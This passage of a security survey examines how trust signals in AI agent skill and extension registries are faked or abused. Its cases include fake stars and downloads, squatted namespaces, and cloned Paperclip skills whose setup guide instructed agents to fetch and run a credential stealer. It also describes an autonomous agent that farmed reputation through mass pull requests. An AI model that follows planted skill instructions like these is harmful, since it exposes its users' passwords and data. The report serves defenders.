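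The researchers also searched the text of each skill for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running shell commands, using the network or reading passwords. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of the 64,324 skills they could read, with shell commands in 58% and network access in 57%. The rules are crude, since a web address in the instructions can count as network access. Nearly all the matches came from text patterns rather than permissions that authors had declared, and the researchers had not yet tested the rules against independently labelled skills. The 85% is therefore closer to the share of skills that a reviewer should open than to the share that could do harm.

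Skills with at least one comment showed signs of 2.9 kinds of access on average, compared with 2.3 for skills with no stars or comments, so skills with more signs of access did not get less scrutiny. People may comment more on skills that do more. But 42,160 skills with no stars or comments still showed at least one sign of access.

### Still listed does not mean safe

Where reviews are missing, a registry might use simple facts it already holds. The researchers tested whether any of seven such facts predicted that a skill listed in June would still be listed in July: downloads, whether the skill has any stars, whether it has more than one version, the number of versions, the number of files, whether it includes scripts, and the number of scripts. A relationship counted only if it kept its direction and rough strength between the March and June data, remained after adjusting for the skill's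 age, and held among skills created by 20 March.

None of the seven measures passed, and downloads did especially badly. Skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared in the March data, but more in the June data. Among only the older skills in the June data, those that stayed listed again had fewer downloads, and after adjusting for age, a one-standard-deviation increase in (logged) downloads went with about half the odds of staying listed. The reversal comes partly from the mix of ages in a registry that had doubled in size in three months. Any trust score that a registry had tuned to the March data would have been wrong by June.

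The study did not test whether downloads and stars can identify malware. A skill can disappear because its author lost interest and deleted it, or because moderators found it malicious or removed it as spam, and the data do not separate these cases. A skill can stay because it is harmless or because nobody has noticed what it does. The result also depends on a small group, since only 1,601 of 65,175 listings disappeared between June and July. The study compares skills with human judgements of risk only in a separate audit of ClawHub's scanners, which covers 180 skills.

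Popular older skills might have disappeared more often because moderators look at popular skills first, or because malware authors inflate their downloads. Outsiders can no longer easily check either explanation, because during the study ClawHub stopped serving the text of comments and the public archive of published skills went offline. Researchers can still count comments on ClawHub but can't check whether real users wrote them.

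### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub publishes enough data for that kind of check. Users can star a repository, much as they would like a post, and developers often look at the number of stars when choosing software. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) looked for fakes among 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. They searched for the traces left by merchants, who usually sell stars in batches of at least 50 and promise quick delivery.

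The tool looks for accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at around the same time. A group must include at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received at least 25 stars from those accounts within 30 days. Genuine fans might do this for one project, but they are unlikely to do it for ten.

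The two patterns matched 6.0 million stars. Some of these belonged to well-known projects that had probably not bought them, since fake accounts also star popular repositories to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up more than half of that month's stars, and where suspected fake stars were more than a tenth of the overall total. That left 18,617 repositories, 3.81 million stars and about 301,000 accounts.

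When tested on a known malware operation that had used fake stars, the method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. False alarms are harder to estimate, because outsiders don't know which stars were bought. A substitute measure is the share of flagged repositories that had disappeared from GitHub, which was 90%, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were involved in some kind of abuse, though GitHub may delete repositories and accounts because of the same unusual patterns that the tool looks for, whether or not the deletions are justified.

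Fake stars were rare until 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 16.7% of repositories that received 50 or more stars had fake star campaigns. Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which He and colleagues infer were mainly malware in disguise. The rest included many AI and blockchain projects whose owners probably wanted to impress users or investors.

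Buying stars seems to attract real ones only briefly. In a statistical model of monthly star counts by Hao He and colleagues, 1% more real stars in one month went with 0.36% more real stars in the next, while 1% more fake stars went with only 0.07% more. After two months, the association for fake stars turned slightly negative. The researchers advise honest projects against buying stars. They also warn that the model can't prove cause and effect, because a project whose owner buys stars may be badly run in other ways.

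A malware author has no reason to care what happens in the third month. Of the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days, which matches the attacker in the theory who steals quickly.

The accounts that supplied the stars lasted much longer. Those that starred repositories in lockstep stayed active for about as long as ordinary users did, and many survived the deletion of the repositories they had promoted, so they could promote new ones immediately. He et al. also found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, and suspect that GitHub removes fake accounts and malware without linking the two. This may be the study's most useful finding for re-listing, because whoever removes a malicious package could also check which other packages its promoters had praised.

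Few campaigns spread far beyond GitHub. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub's Trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages, and 229 were linked to packages in registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). About 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. The data end ten months before Anthropic introduced the skill format, so they don't cover skills directly. But anyone who checks the GitHub repository behind a Skills.sh listing before installing will see its stars.

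### Packages published to earn tokens

Most fake stars aim to persuade people, but developers have also flooded npm with packages to influence a payment formula. The tea protocol pays open-source developers in a cryptocurrency token. According to Sonatype, a software security company, the payment depends on how popular and widely used their packages are. Sonatype reported about 15,000 of these packages in April 2024.

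The formula gives credit when other packages depend on yours, so the simplest way to raise a score is to publish more packages and make them depend on each other. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) found that most of the projects with the highest scores on tea's test network had already disappeared from npm or been replaced by a security placeholder. Circles of packages that depend on each other inflate scores in the same way as the circle of fake accounts that beat EigenTrust.

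In November 2025 several companies reported a much larger wave, and disagreed about its size:

- Infosecurity Magazine's *“IndonesianFoods” npm Worm Publishes 44,000 Malicious Packages* mentions at least 11 accounts and a campaign more than two years old.
- Polkovnychenko (2025), in *Big Red*, counted about 80,000 packages. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* traces roughly that number to 18 accounts.
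- AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* gives the highest figure, for packages found between 24 October and 12 November.
- Snyk, another security company, estimated only 4,000 to 5,000 packages and put the larger figures down to extra versions of the same ones.

The gap may come partly from scope, since Snyk was counting copies of about five original packages, while AWS searched for anything linked to tea. AWS also had each package entered separately in a public database of malicious packages, so its total is unlikely to consist mainly of repeated versions. One entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-67663* (2025), covers a package called "defeated-ivory-lamprey" and describes scripts that publish new packages under random names to inflate their developers' reputation scores.

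The script ran only when somebody started it by hand, although news reports called this a worm. AWS found no overtly malicious code, and Snyk reported that downloads were usually under 20 a month. The farmers fooled hardly anybody and did not need to, because they needed only a program to count the packages. The harm was to the registry and to people searching it.

The 18 accounts would have published more than 4,000 packages each on average. A limit on uploads per account would have stopped that or forced the farmers to open many more accounts, so this was an undemanding sybil attack. Some signals that are supposed to take effort to fake also take little. The tea farmers used a script to create packages that depend on others, though *SourceBroken* (2025), which examines the SourceRank score for open-source packages, suggests that an attacker might find it laborious to do this for a malicious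 package. SourceRank also rewards packages that are at least six months old, but an attacker can publish something harmless first and add the malicious code later.

### Missing feedback makes forgery cheaper

The formula for k makes the number of fake ratings an attacker needs proportional to the number of honest ones, so an extension with no honest feedback is the easiest to promote. On ClawHub, one star from a friend's account would put a skill ahead of most of the registry by star count.

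A minimum star count would not keep out malicious skills. If a registry showed new users only skills with at least 50 stars, most honest ClawHub publishers would disappear from view, while a malware author could buy 50 stars in one order and stay visible. Paying users or publishers to produce more feedback would help only if the registry could tell real feedback from fake, since people also gamed the tea protocol, which began as a way to reward useful work.

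Filtering out forged feedback left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no feedback at all. In that position, a registry stops giving false assurance but has no better basis than before for deciding whom to trust. Even a perfect detector of fake feedback would miss a banned publisher who returns with a new account and no stars, because that publisher hasn't forged anything yet.

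## Case reports: trust that was faked, borrowed or built up and then abused

Case reports follow one package or campaign closely enough to give some idea of how often a false signal led somebody to install malware, which counts of fake stars and ratings don't measure. They cover only attacks that somebody found. In 2026, security researchers described people who inflated download counts, published under other people's names, or let a harmless copy gather installs before adding malware to it. They also found abandoned names that a stranger could take over, along with the trust attached to them.

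### Downloads that nobody made

In March 2026 researchers at Silverfort, an identity security company, pushed their own skill to the top of its category on ClawHub. According to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, a flaw in the registry let them raise the skill's download count without downloading anything. The skill offered to manage Outlook mail and calendars. Whenever it ran, it also sent Silverfort the user's name and the machine's network name through a function labelled as telemetry. ClawHub did not identify the skill as malicious.

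Silverfort's researchers requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill led its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. The number of people affected was probably much lower, because a mail skill may run many times a day for one person. Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, so it is uncertain how many of the runs the fake downloads caused.

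The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked theirs, citing its high score in ClawHub's search, which took downloads into account. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that an agent choosing its own extensions can be misled by the same signal as a person.

The size of the effect is surprising because, according to OpenClaw's API reference, downloads play only a small, log-scaled part in search ranking. A listing with 20,000 downloads gets about 1.6 times the bonus of one with 515, the median in June. Either ClawHub gave downloads more weight in March, or a small bonus was enough to change the order of skills that matched the query about equally well.

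ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. The Stack describes a similar, earlier case from when OpenClaw had a different name. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, used a "trivial vulnerability" to push a harmless backdoored skill to the top of the download charts. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly stopped the experiment.

Criminals have also faked popularity. Li and colleagues cite the security firm Mitiga, which saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and post positive reviews of them. They also cite Authmind, which found a malicious skill ranked first in its category during the ClawHavoc campaign. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how attackers uploaded 428 harmless versions of one npm package in two hours. When they added malicious code three days later, the package already had more than 30,000 downloads,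 most of them apparently automated. The many versions also made its release history look long, although anyone who checked the dates would have seen that it was three days old.

### Names that belong to somebody else

A namespace such as @openclaw is supposed to identify the publisher. In June 2026 Manifold Security, a company that rates agent extensions, found 23 plugins under @openclaw and @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that 557 of ClawHub's 1,508 plugins had a namespace at the time, so about one in 24 of those falsely carried an official name.

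ClawHub's rule that only an owner may publish under an official name did not cover packages already on the registry, as Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains. Some of the 23 plugins had names that suggested they were part of the platform itself, such as @openclaw/security-gate and @openclaw/fiat-wallet. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that ClawHub unlisted all 23 and added a procedure for disputed names.

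Manifold found no malicious code in the versions it reviewed. Some of the publishers may have thought that a plugin made for OpenClaw belonged under that name, so this case is better evidence of a weakness than of an attack. Malware authors had already borrowed an official name without using a namespace. In early February, Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* described a skill called "clawhub" that posed as the registry's own command-line tool. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but a variant called "clawdhub1" was still online with nearly 100 installs.

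Open VSX, a registry of code editor extensions run by the Eclipse Foundation, has a larger version of the problem. Microsoft reserves its marketplace for its own editor, so rival editors such as Cursor and Windsurf get extensions from Open VSX. The two registries keep separate records of who owns a name, so if a developer has published an extension only with Microsoft, anybody can claim its name on Open VSX.

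In the summer of 2026, somebody uploaded copies of popular extensions from Microsoft's marketplace to another registry, Open VSX. Pluto Security found 150 copies, whose originals had more than 46 million installs in total on Microsoft's marketplace. Nearly every copy had its own throwaway account, with a generated name and a stock photograph. The copy of an extension called Wolf showed 1.5 million downloads after 16 days, while the original had 962,000 on Microsoft's marketplace. None of the copies contained malware, but many now ran every time the editor started, and the editors install updates automatically by default, so the owner could have added malware later.

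Open VSX warned visitors to its website that the accounts were not verified owners of the names, but few people install extensions from the website. When a user moved to Cursor or Windsurf and imported their old extensions, the editor fetched each one from Open VSX by name and showed no warning. When a user installed an extension manually, the editor showed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the publisher, but it displayed the copied name instead of the account that had uploaded the files.

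Pluto tested this by claiming the unused name of a real extension and uploading a harmless stand-in. It was downloaded 288 times in six days. Pluto counts these as 288 machines, which may be too many because mirrors and security scanners also download new packages.

The next group of counterfeits did send data. Between 26 July and 1 August 2026, 77 extensions appeared on Open VSX with the names, namespaces and descriptions of real extensions from publishers including AMD, LEGO Education and a US federal agency. Unrelated accounts had published them, mostly as version 0.0.1, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026). None did what its listing advertised. They showed a message saying they were active and contacted a domain registered 11 days before the first upload.

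Of the 77 extensions, 58 sent little more than the machine's name. The other 19 also collected the username, details of the open code repository and the identity of any automated build system. Manifold, which also found these extensions, reported no theft of source code or passwords. The listings for the 19 had a telemetry section that described most of the collection accurately. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, the listings stated that the extensions would send only the names of build-system settings, but the code also sent their values, which can include the full name of a private repository.

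The 19 packages also reported whether a project's configuration file had installed them automatically. Nobody looks at the publisher, version number or download count during an automatic installation, so even an accurate trust signal is useless unless the installing program checks it. Gooding (2026) reports in *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* that Open VSX removed the packages by 3 August and later released three blocked names to the publishers the packages had impersonated.

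### Skills that were clean for their first week

In the clearest case of trust built up and then abused, the attacker needed nine days. Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose developers publish a set of skills for it. On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a similar name, getpaperclipai, and copied the whole project into it. By 5 July the copied skills were on Skills.sh, and one already had 2,264 installs. The files were still identical to the originals.

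Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker then added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July. On 11 July they added a setup guide to the skills that told the agent to download and run a program that searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. That day the family was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, and the skills were still trending when Zenity noticed them late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

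The main file of each skill described a legitimate task. The malicious command was in a separate guide, which the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several of the skills sent the agent to another skill that led to this guide, so a scanner that read only the SKILL.md files could have found nothing wrong. The guide also warned the agent against the genuine installer and described the attacker's copy as the only supported one.

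The install count and the trending list failed as trust signals, although both were accurate or nearly accurate measures of the skills' popularity. They were attached to a listing whose contents changed. Skills.sh fetches files from GitHub at each installation, so the attacker's edits did not force a new review.

Defenders caught the same attacker much faster on PyPI, the registry for Python packages. On 13 July the attacker published a package there with a similar password stealer, and defenders reported it in under two hours. They spotted a second package, published on 20 July, within an hour. The packages and the skills all sent stolen data to the same address, but neither discovery led anyone to the skills, which stayed online for almost two more weeks. An attacker caught twice on one registry can keep a good standing on another if nobody compares the two.

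### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, the counters for the Paperclip family totalled more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put that number in its headline, next to the word "victims". The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* was more careful and included Zenity's warning that the number was a total of downloads. Zenity does not know how many people the attack affected.

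The headline total counts the same installation several times. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, an average of about 7,770 each. The counts would probably differ more if people had chosen the six skills separately, so users or programs were probably installing the whole family at once. Zenity's later screenshots show several skills with nearly 300,000 installs each. Six times 300,000 is 1.8 million, roughly the headline total, so the family may have been installed fewer than 300,000 times.

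Even the install count can differ from the number of users, because one person may install a skill on several machines and an automated build may install it again every time it runs. Skills.sh counts installs through its command-line tool only when telemetry is on, so it misses some users, and a script could create any number of extra installs. A three-day-old copy had a skill with 2,264 installs, which is suspicious, though Zenity does not accuse the attacker of inflating the count.

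Not every installation led to a theft. The agent had to open and follow the setup guide, or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. From 30 July, the program could also start automatically when somebody installed that copy. But one theft from a company's build system could expose many people who had never heard of the skill.

### Contribution records, from XZ Utils to AI agents

The best-known case of patiently built trust predates agent skills. XZ Utils is a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it, became a maintainer, and in 2024 released versions with a backdoor meant to give remote control of Linux servers. According to *אין לנו כלים להתמודד*, a report by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, the preparation took almost three years, and the backdoor was discovered by luck just before it could reach millions of systems.

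The account's contributions were real work that other people had reviewed and accepted, so a system that rates accounts by past conduct would have rated this one highly until the day of the release. A long newcomer period does not stop an attacker who, like this one, is willing to complete it.

AI agents may make such a record much easier to build. An account called Kai Gritun joined GitHub on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Kikar HaShabbat reports that 22 projects accepted its changes. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer its services, citing its accepted work on OpenClaw. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that one of these emails reached Nolan Lawson, a developer at the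 security company Socket, which called the behaviour "reputation farming" and warned that it could lead to supply chain attacks.

There are no reports of malicious code in these contributions, and the sender identified itself as an AI agent in its email. The agent's owner may have wanted only paid work. The comparison with XZ Utils is also limited, because 22 small accepted changes do not make anyone a maintainer. But they improve a GitHub profile, and both ClawHub and Skilldex use GitHub accounts to identify publishers.

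People padded their profiles before agents could do it for them. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, relays maintainers' reports of accounts that commented on or approved discussions that were already closed. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, describes accepted contributions as "a kind of currency" for job seekers in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, and suspects that many new contributors have never used the software they offer to fix.

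Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that projects rarely accepted pull requests they had labelled as AI slop, and usually closed them within three days. But the study covers only contributions that maintainers recognised as slop, so it would miss a good contribution from an agent with bad intentions.

GitHub now lets projects limit who may open pull requests. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this reduces poor submissions but does not solve the problem of trust, because the malicious releases of XZ Utils and of the Shai-Hulud worm both came from accounts that projects already trusted.

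### Names that their owners abandoned

Instead of building a reputation, an attacker can take over one that somebody else has earned. The GlassWorm attackers stole publishers' logins on Open VSX with leaked access tokens, according to heise online's *Open VSX*. Buying an account, as in Tadelis's model, would have the same result, though none of these reports documents a sale. An attacker can also claim a developer's old GitHub username after the developer renames the account.

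*Context Matters* measured how many skills listed in registries could be taken over through abandoned GitHub usernames. The researchers registered the usernames and checked whether GitHub would allow a repository under the old name, without creating it. Seven repositories were open to takeover. Skills.sh listed 77 skills from five of them, and another registry, SkillsDirectory, listed 44 skills from the other two. The researchers kept the usernames so that nobody else could use them.

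The 121 skills are about 0.1% of the roughly 110,000 entries on the two registries. That count is a minimum, because GitHub accounts have to be opened by hand, so the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. An attacker would reach few people through a typical one, but would not have to persuade them to try something new.

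A listing that refers to a repository by name would probably keep its install count after a takeover. But the account behind it would be new, so a registry could catch many of these cases by checking whether the publisher's account is newer than the skill.

Some skills name software packages that nobody has registered, because language models sometimes invent package names when they write scripts. An attacker can then register the invented name. Li and colleagues cite Aikido Security, a company that found skills with instructions to run packages that did not exist until attackers registered them. The skill's author may be entirely honest, and a good record then makes the attacker's package look trustworthy.

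### Scores on the day before

The formula in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* gives a rough idea of how a reputation score would have treated these packages just before they did harm. It combines provenance (P), behaviour (B), community (C) and history (H). None of the packages had a known security incident, and no inspection had yet found anything wrong with them, so B and H would both have been 1. The score then reduces to

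T = 0.5 + 0.3P + 0.2C

Nobody ran the formula on these cases, and the values of P and C below are estimates. C is 0.5 for a new package with many downloads but no reviews.

| Package | P | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest beginner's first skill | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Silverfort's skill with fake downloads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Cloned Paperclip skill on 10 July | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Plugin under @openclaw, if the score relies on the name | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
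| The same plugin, if the score relies on the account | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| XZ Utils before the backdoor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |

P and C can't be negative, so every one of these packages would have scored at least as high as the honest beginner. Any minimum score that let the beginner in would have let them in too. Better estimates would not change this, because it follows from the two inputs that were still clean.

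A check on account age alone would have separated some of these cases from established publishers. The organisation behind the Paperclip clones was eight days old on 10 July, and most of the 150 accounts Pluto found were a few weeks old at the time. But the check could not have told those accounts from a student's first account, and XZ Utils would have passed it.

### Who reports the cases, and what they leave out

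Most of these reports come from companies with something to sell. Silverfort's article recommends its own security plugin for OpenClaw. Manifold, which found both the 23 plugins and the 77 extensions, sells a competing kind of trust signal, so it has a reason to publicise failures of the registries' own signals. SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026) describes Manifold's score, which grades a publisher's origins and the risk in a tool's behaviour. The basic facts are still fairly secure, because the registries removed the packages or fixed the flaws, but claims about scale and motive deserve more doubt.

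The reports also include only attacks that got past a trust signal and were later discovered. Nobody would write an article about a malicious skill that users avoided because of its low download count or unverified label. Readers therefore cannot tell from these cases how often trust signals fail, or how many honest publishers a stricter rule would exclude.

*Context Matters* comes closer to giving a base rate. On Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of 62,219 skills. Popularity made little difference: the share was 16.2% among skills with more than 1,000 installs and 21.4% among skills from repositories with more than 1,000 stars. But a flag is weak evidence of malice. The researchers sampled 2,887 skills that two stricter tests had both flagged and compared each one with the rest of its repository. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

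Judging by the Paperclip clones, this percentage may be too low. The comparison counts a skill as less suspicious if it fits the project around it, and the attacker had copied the entire genuine project. The test also covered at most 200 lines of the skill's main file and the project's introduction, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files, so it could easily have missed a command in a separate setup guide. The researchers warn that a sophisticated attacker could build a harmless-looking repository around a malicious skill.

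Attackers who want their skills copied widely may not need stars. *Skill Constellations* (2026) used dated file histories to trace 2,193,119 adoptions of skills by GitHub repositories. Almost all the copies came from a few repositories, and star counts did not identify them. Reviewing the 100 repositories that ranked highest in the copying network would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars.

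## Tracking studies: what happens after a malicious package is removed

After a registry removes a malicious package, the publisher can give up, upload something different or list the same package again. Telling these outcomes apart requires keeping the removed files and comparing them with later uploads, which nobody seems to have done systematically for agent extensions. The evidence consists of several counts of malicious skills on ClawHub, one follow-up on whether known malicious skills were still listed, and reports by security companies that recognised an attacker's second attempt. Most of it concerns the ClawHavoc campaign, which reached ClawHub at the end of January 2026.

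### How many skills ClawHavoc involved

The ClawHavoc skills offered features such as wallet trackers, YouTube summaries and automatic updates. Their documentation told users to install a helper program first. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the instructions directed Windows users to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside, and Mac users to a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

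Published counts of the malicious skills differ by more than a factor of ten. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists them by account. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, covers everything that ClawHub had ever held. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) counts only the skills that Snyk's researchers had confirmed by hand as malicious.

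| Date | Source | What the count covers | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
| 5 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub | 76 |
| 5 February | Antiy | Packages in ClawHub's history, from twelve accounts | 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |

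The first two counts mostly cover the same skills. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 skills to one campaign, and OpenSourceMalware found 354 from a single account, hightower6eu, which was still uploading on 2 February.

Antiy's much higher number probably comes from counting packages instead of skills. It counts 677 packages for hightower6eu, but its own timeline shows 354 skills for that account. For the second-largest account, sakaen736jih, Antiy counts 390 packages, while Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* counts 199 skills. Both accounts have nearly two packages per skill, as they would if most skills had two versions. Together, the two accounts had about 553 skills. Even if each of Antiy's other 117 packages was a different skill, the total would be about 670.

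Koi's count of 824 is higher, but it came eleven days later and appears to be a running total that includes skills ClawHub had already removed. By then Koi had also found malicious skills in about 25 new categories, including fake security scanners.

The count of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had time to review only some of the skills their scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 likely to be malicious.

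The twelve accounts are also a minimum. Bitdefender's examples include two skills from an account called devbd1, which is not on Antiy's list.

### A follow-up on 627 malicious skills

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a tracking study in *From Instructions to Exploits*. They took a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills on 20 April 2026, identified the malicious ones, and checked on 15 July whether those skills were still in the registry.

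Their scanner translates a skill's written instructions into a simple program and joins it to the skill's scripts, so it can trace data between them. One example skill helps users edit presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit, and the script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. The instructions look harmless on their own, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so the theft is visible only when the two are read together. In a test on 234 skills, half of them malicious, the scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious ones on average, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct.

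The scanner flagged 2,473 skills in the full snapshot. Zhao and colleagues ran these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, to see whether the skills would steal them, and then reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious. Two publishers accounted for 88% of these: hightower6eu with 354 and sakaen736jih with 198.

By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 could still be identified in ClawHub's public records. ClawHub had labelled 19 of them malicious and four suspicious. Since ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it labels malicious, probably only the four suspicious ones could still have been installed.

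The overall removal rate of 96% depends heavily on the two big, well-publicised accounts. All 552 of their skills had disappeared, as expected after two account bans. Of the 75 malicious skills from the other, smaller publishers, 23 (31%) still had a record in July, although ClawHub had labelled them.

The snapshot may also be older than its date suggests. OpenSourceMalware reported in early February that ClawHub had deleted the hightower6eu account, yet Zhao and colleagues found 354 of its skills in April, the same number as in February. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) put the whole registry at about 50,000 skills that month, but the snapshot is much closer in size to OpenClaw's public archive, which kept copies of removed skills and had 67,453 entries according to Zhao and colleagues. If the snapshot included archived listings, most of the 627 had already been removed in February,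 and the July check measured the result of five months of moderation instead of three.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the skills' listings, not their contents. If somebody had uploaded one of the 627 skills again in June under a new name and account, the July check would have counted the original as gone and missed the copy. The researchers had the files of all 627 skills and access to the July registry, so they could have searched for copies, but they don't report doing so. The study is good evidence that bans clear known accounts, but it doesn't show whether the publishers came back.

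### Second attempts on ClawHub

Some publishers, or others using their methods, did come back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count each combination of author and skill name as a separate skill, and they note that the same malicious skill can reappear under a new name or a new author, "a pattern we observe among bad actors". They don't report how often this happened.

The fastest known case involved the fake "clawhub" command-line tool described earlier, which had 7,743 downloads when Snyk identified it. Snyk found the variant "clawdhub1" the same day the original disappeared from ClawHub. Snyk describes this as the attacker returning, but the attacker may have uploaded the variant earlier as a spare.

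Duplicate listings were common in this campaign. OpenSourceMalware found 28 copies of one auto-updater skill, all from hightower6eu, with names such as auto-updater-161ks and auto-updater-2yq87. Its table also lists more than 30 variants of the fake ClawHub tool and more than 60 YouTube skills. Removing one listing achieves almost nothing, because a user who searches for the same thing finds another. But 353 of hightower6eu's 354 skills sent Windows users to one of two GitHub repositories, so a filter that blocked those two links would have caught nearly all of them.

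The sakaen736jih account may itself have been a second attempt. It doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's list of 3 February, by which time ClawHub had deleted hightower6eu. Two days later Antiy counted 390 packages under sakaen736jih, and Bitdefender found that the account's skills fetched malware from the same server as the others. An attacker could have opened the second account to replace the first, or could have used both from the start, with OpenSourceMalware noticing only one. None of the reports gives upload dates for sakaen736jih's skills, so it's unclear which happened.

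A clearer case followed within a week. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 37 skills from an account called thiagoruss0 and three from another called stveenli. The skills covered familiar topics, and the names of nearly all of thiagoruss0's skills ended in random letters or digits. The final malware came from the same server as before.

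The attackers had moved the malicious command from the skill files to a website. ClawHub had just started sending every upload to VirusTotal. The earlier skills contained an encoded command that a scanner could recognise, while the new ones contained only an instruction to install "OpenClawCLI" from a website. That website looked like an official OpenClaw page and displayed the malicious command, so VirusTotal had nothing to detect in the skill files. Vercel, which hosted the website, took it down by 9 February.

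At the time, ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw's staff removed the first wave on 3 February, and thiagoruss0's skills were online less than a week later. If ClawHub enforced its rule, the account must already have existed when the removals began. The attacker either had aged accounts in reserve, which is easy because many accounts can age at the same time, or had stolen them.

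There is some evidence that the attackers stole accounts. PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, thinks they may not originally have controlled some of the twelve accounts in Antiy's list, and Tencent calls all twelve compromised. If the two companies are right, banning such an account mostly punishes its real owner and does the attacker little harm. PolySwarm also found that the campaign had moved into ClawHub's comments, where the attackers posted instructions that installed the same malware. They no longer had to publish a skill to do this, and a system that rates publishers and packages would not cover the comments.

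It is also unclear whether the same people were behind all of this. A shared server is better evidence of a link than shared malware, since anyone can rent Atomic Stealer. But OpenSourceMalware points out that several customers of one criminal service might also share a server.

### What was still there after scanning began

ClawHub's scanners made crude attacks rarer. Tencent's April scan found that most of the openly malicious skills from the first wave had gone, while better-disguised ones remained. Its main example was a skill presented as a tool for recovering the state of distributed systems. The skill contacted a remote server, decoded several layers of encoding in the reply and unpacked the result with a Python function that can run any code hidden in the data. It had passed ClawHub's checks. The server no longer responded, so Tencent had to simulate the attack. The skill may have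 been an experiment, since its script was called poc.py, a common abbreviation of "proof of concept".

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two closely resemble ClawHavoc. One account published both on 17 May, about three and a half months after Koi's first report, and presented them as assistants for the trading website TradingView. Each included an instruction for the agent to complete a prerequisite first, which led to a page on a text-sharing site. The page contained an encoded command that installed a password stealer on Macs.

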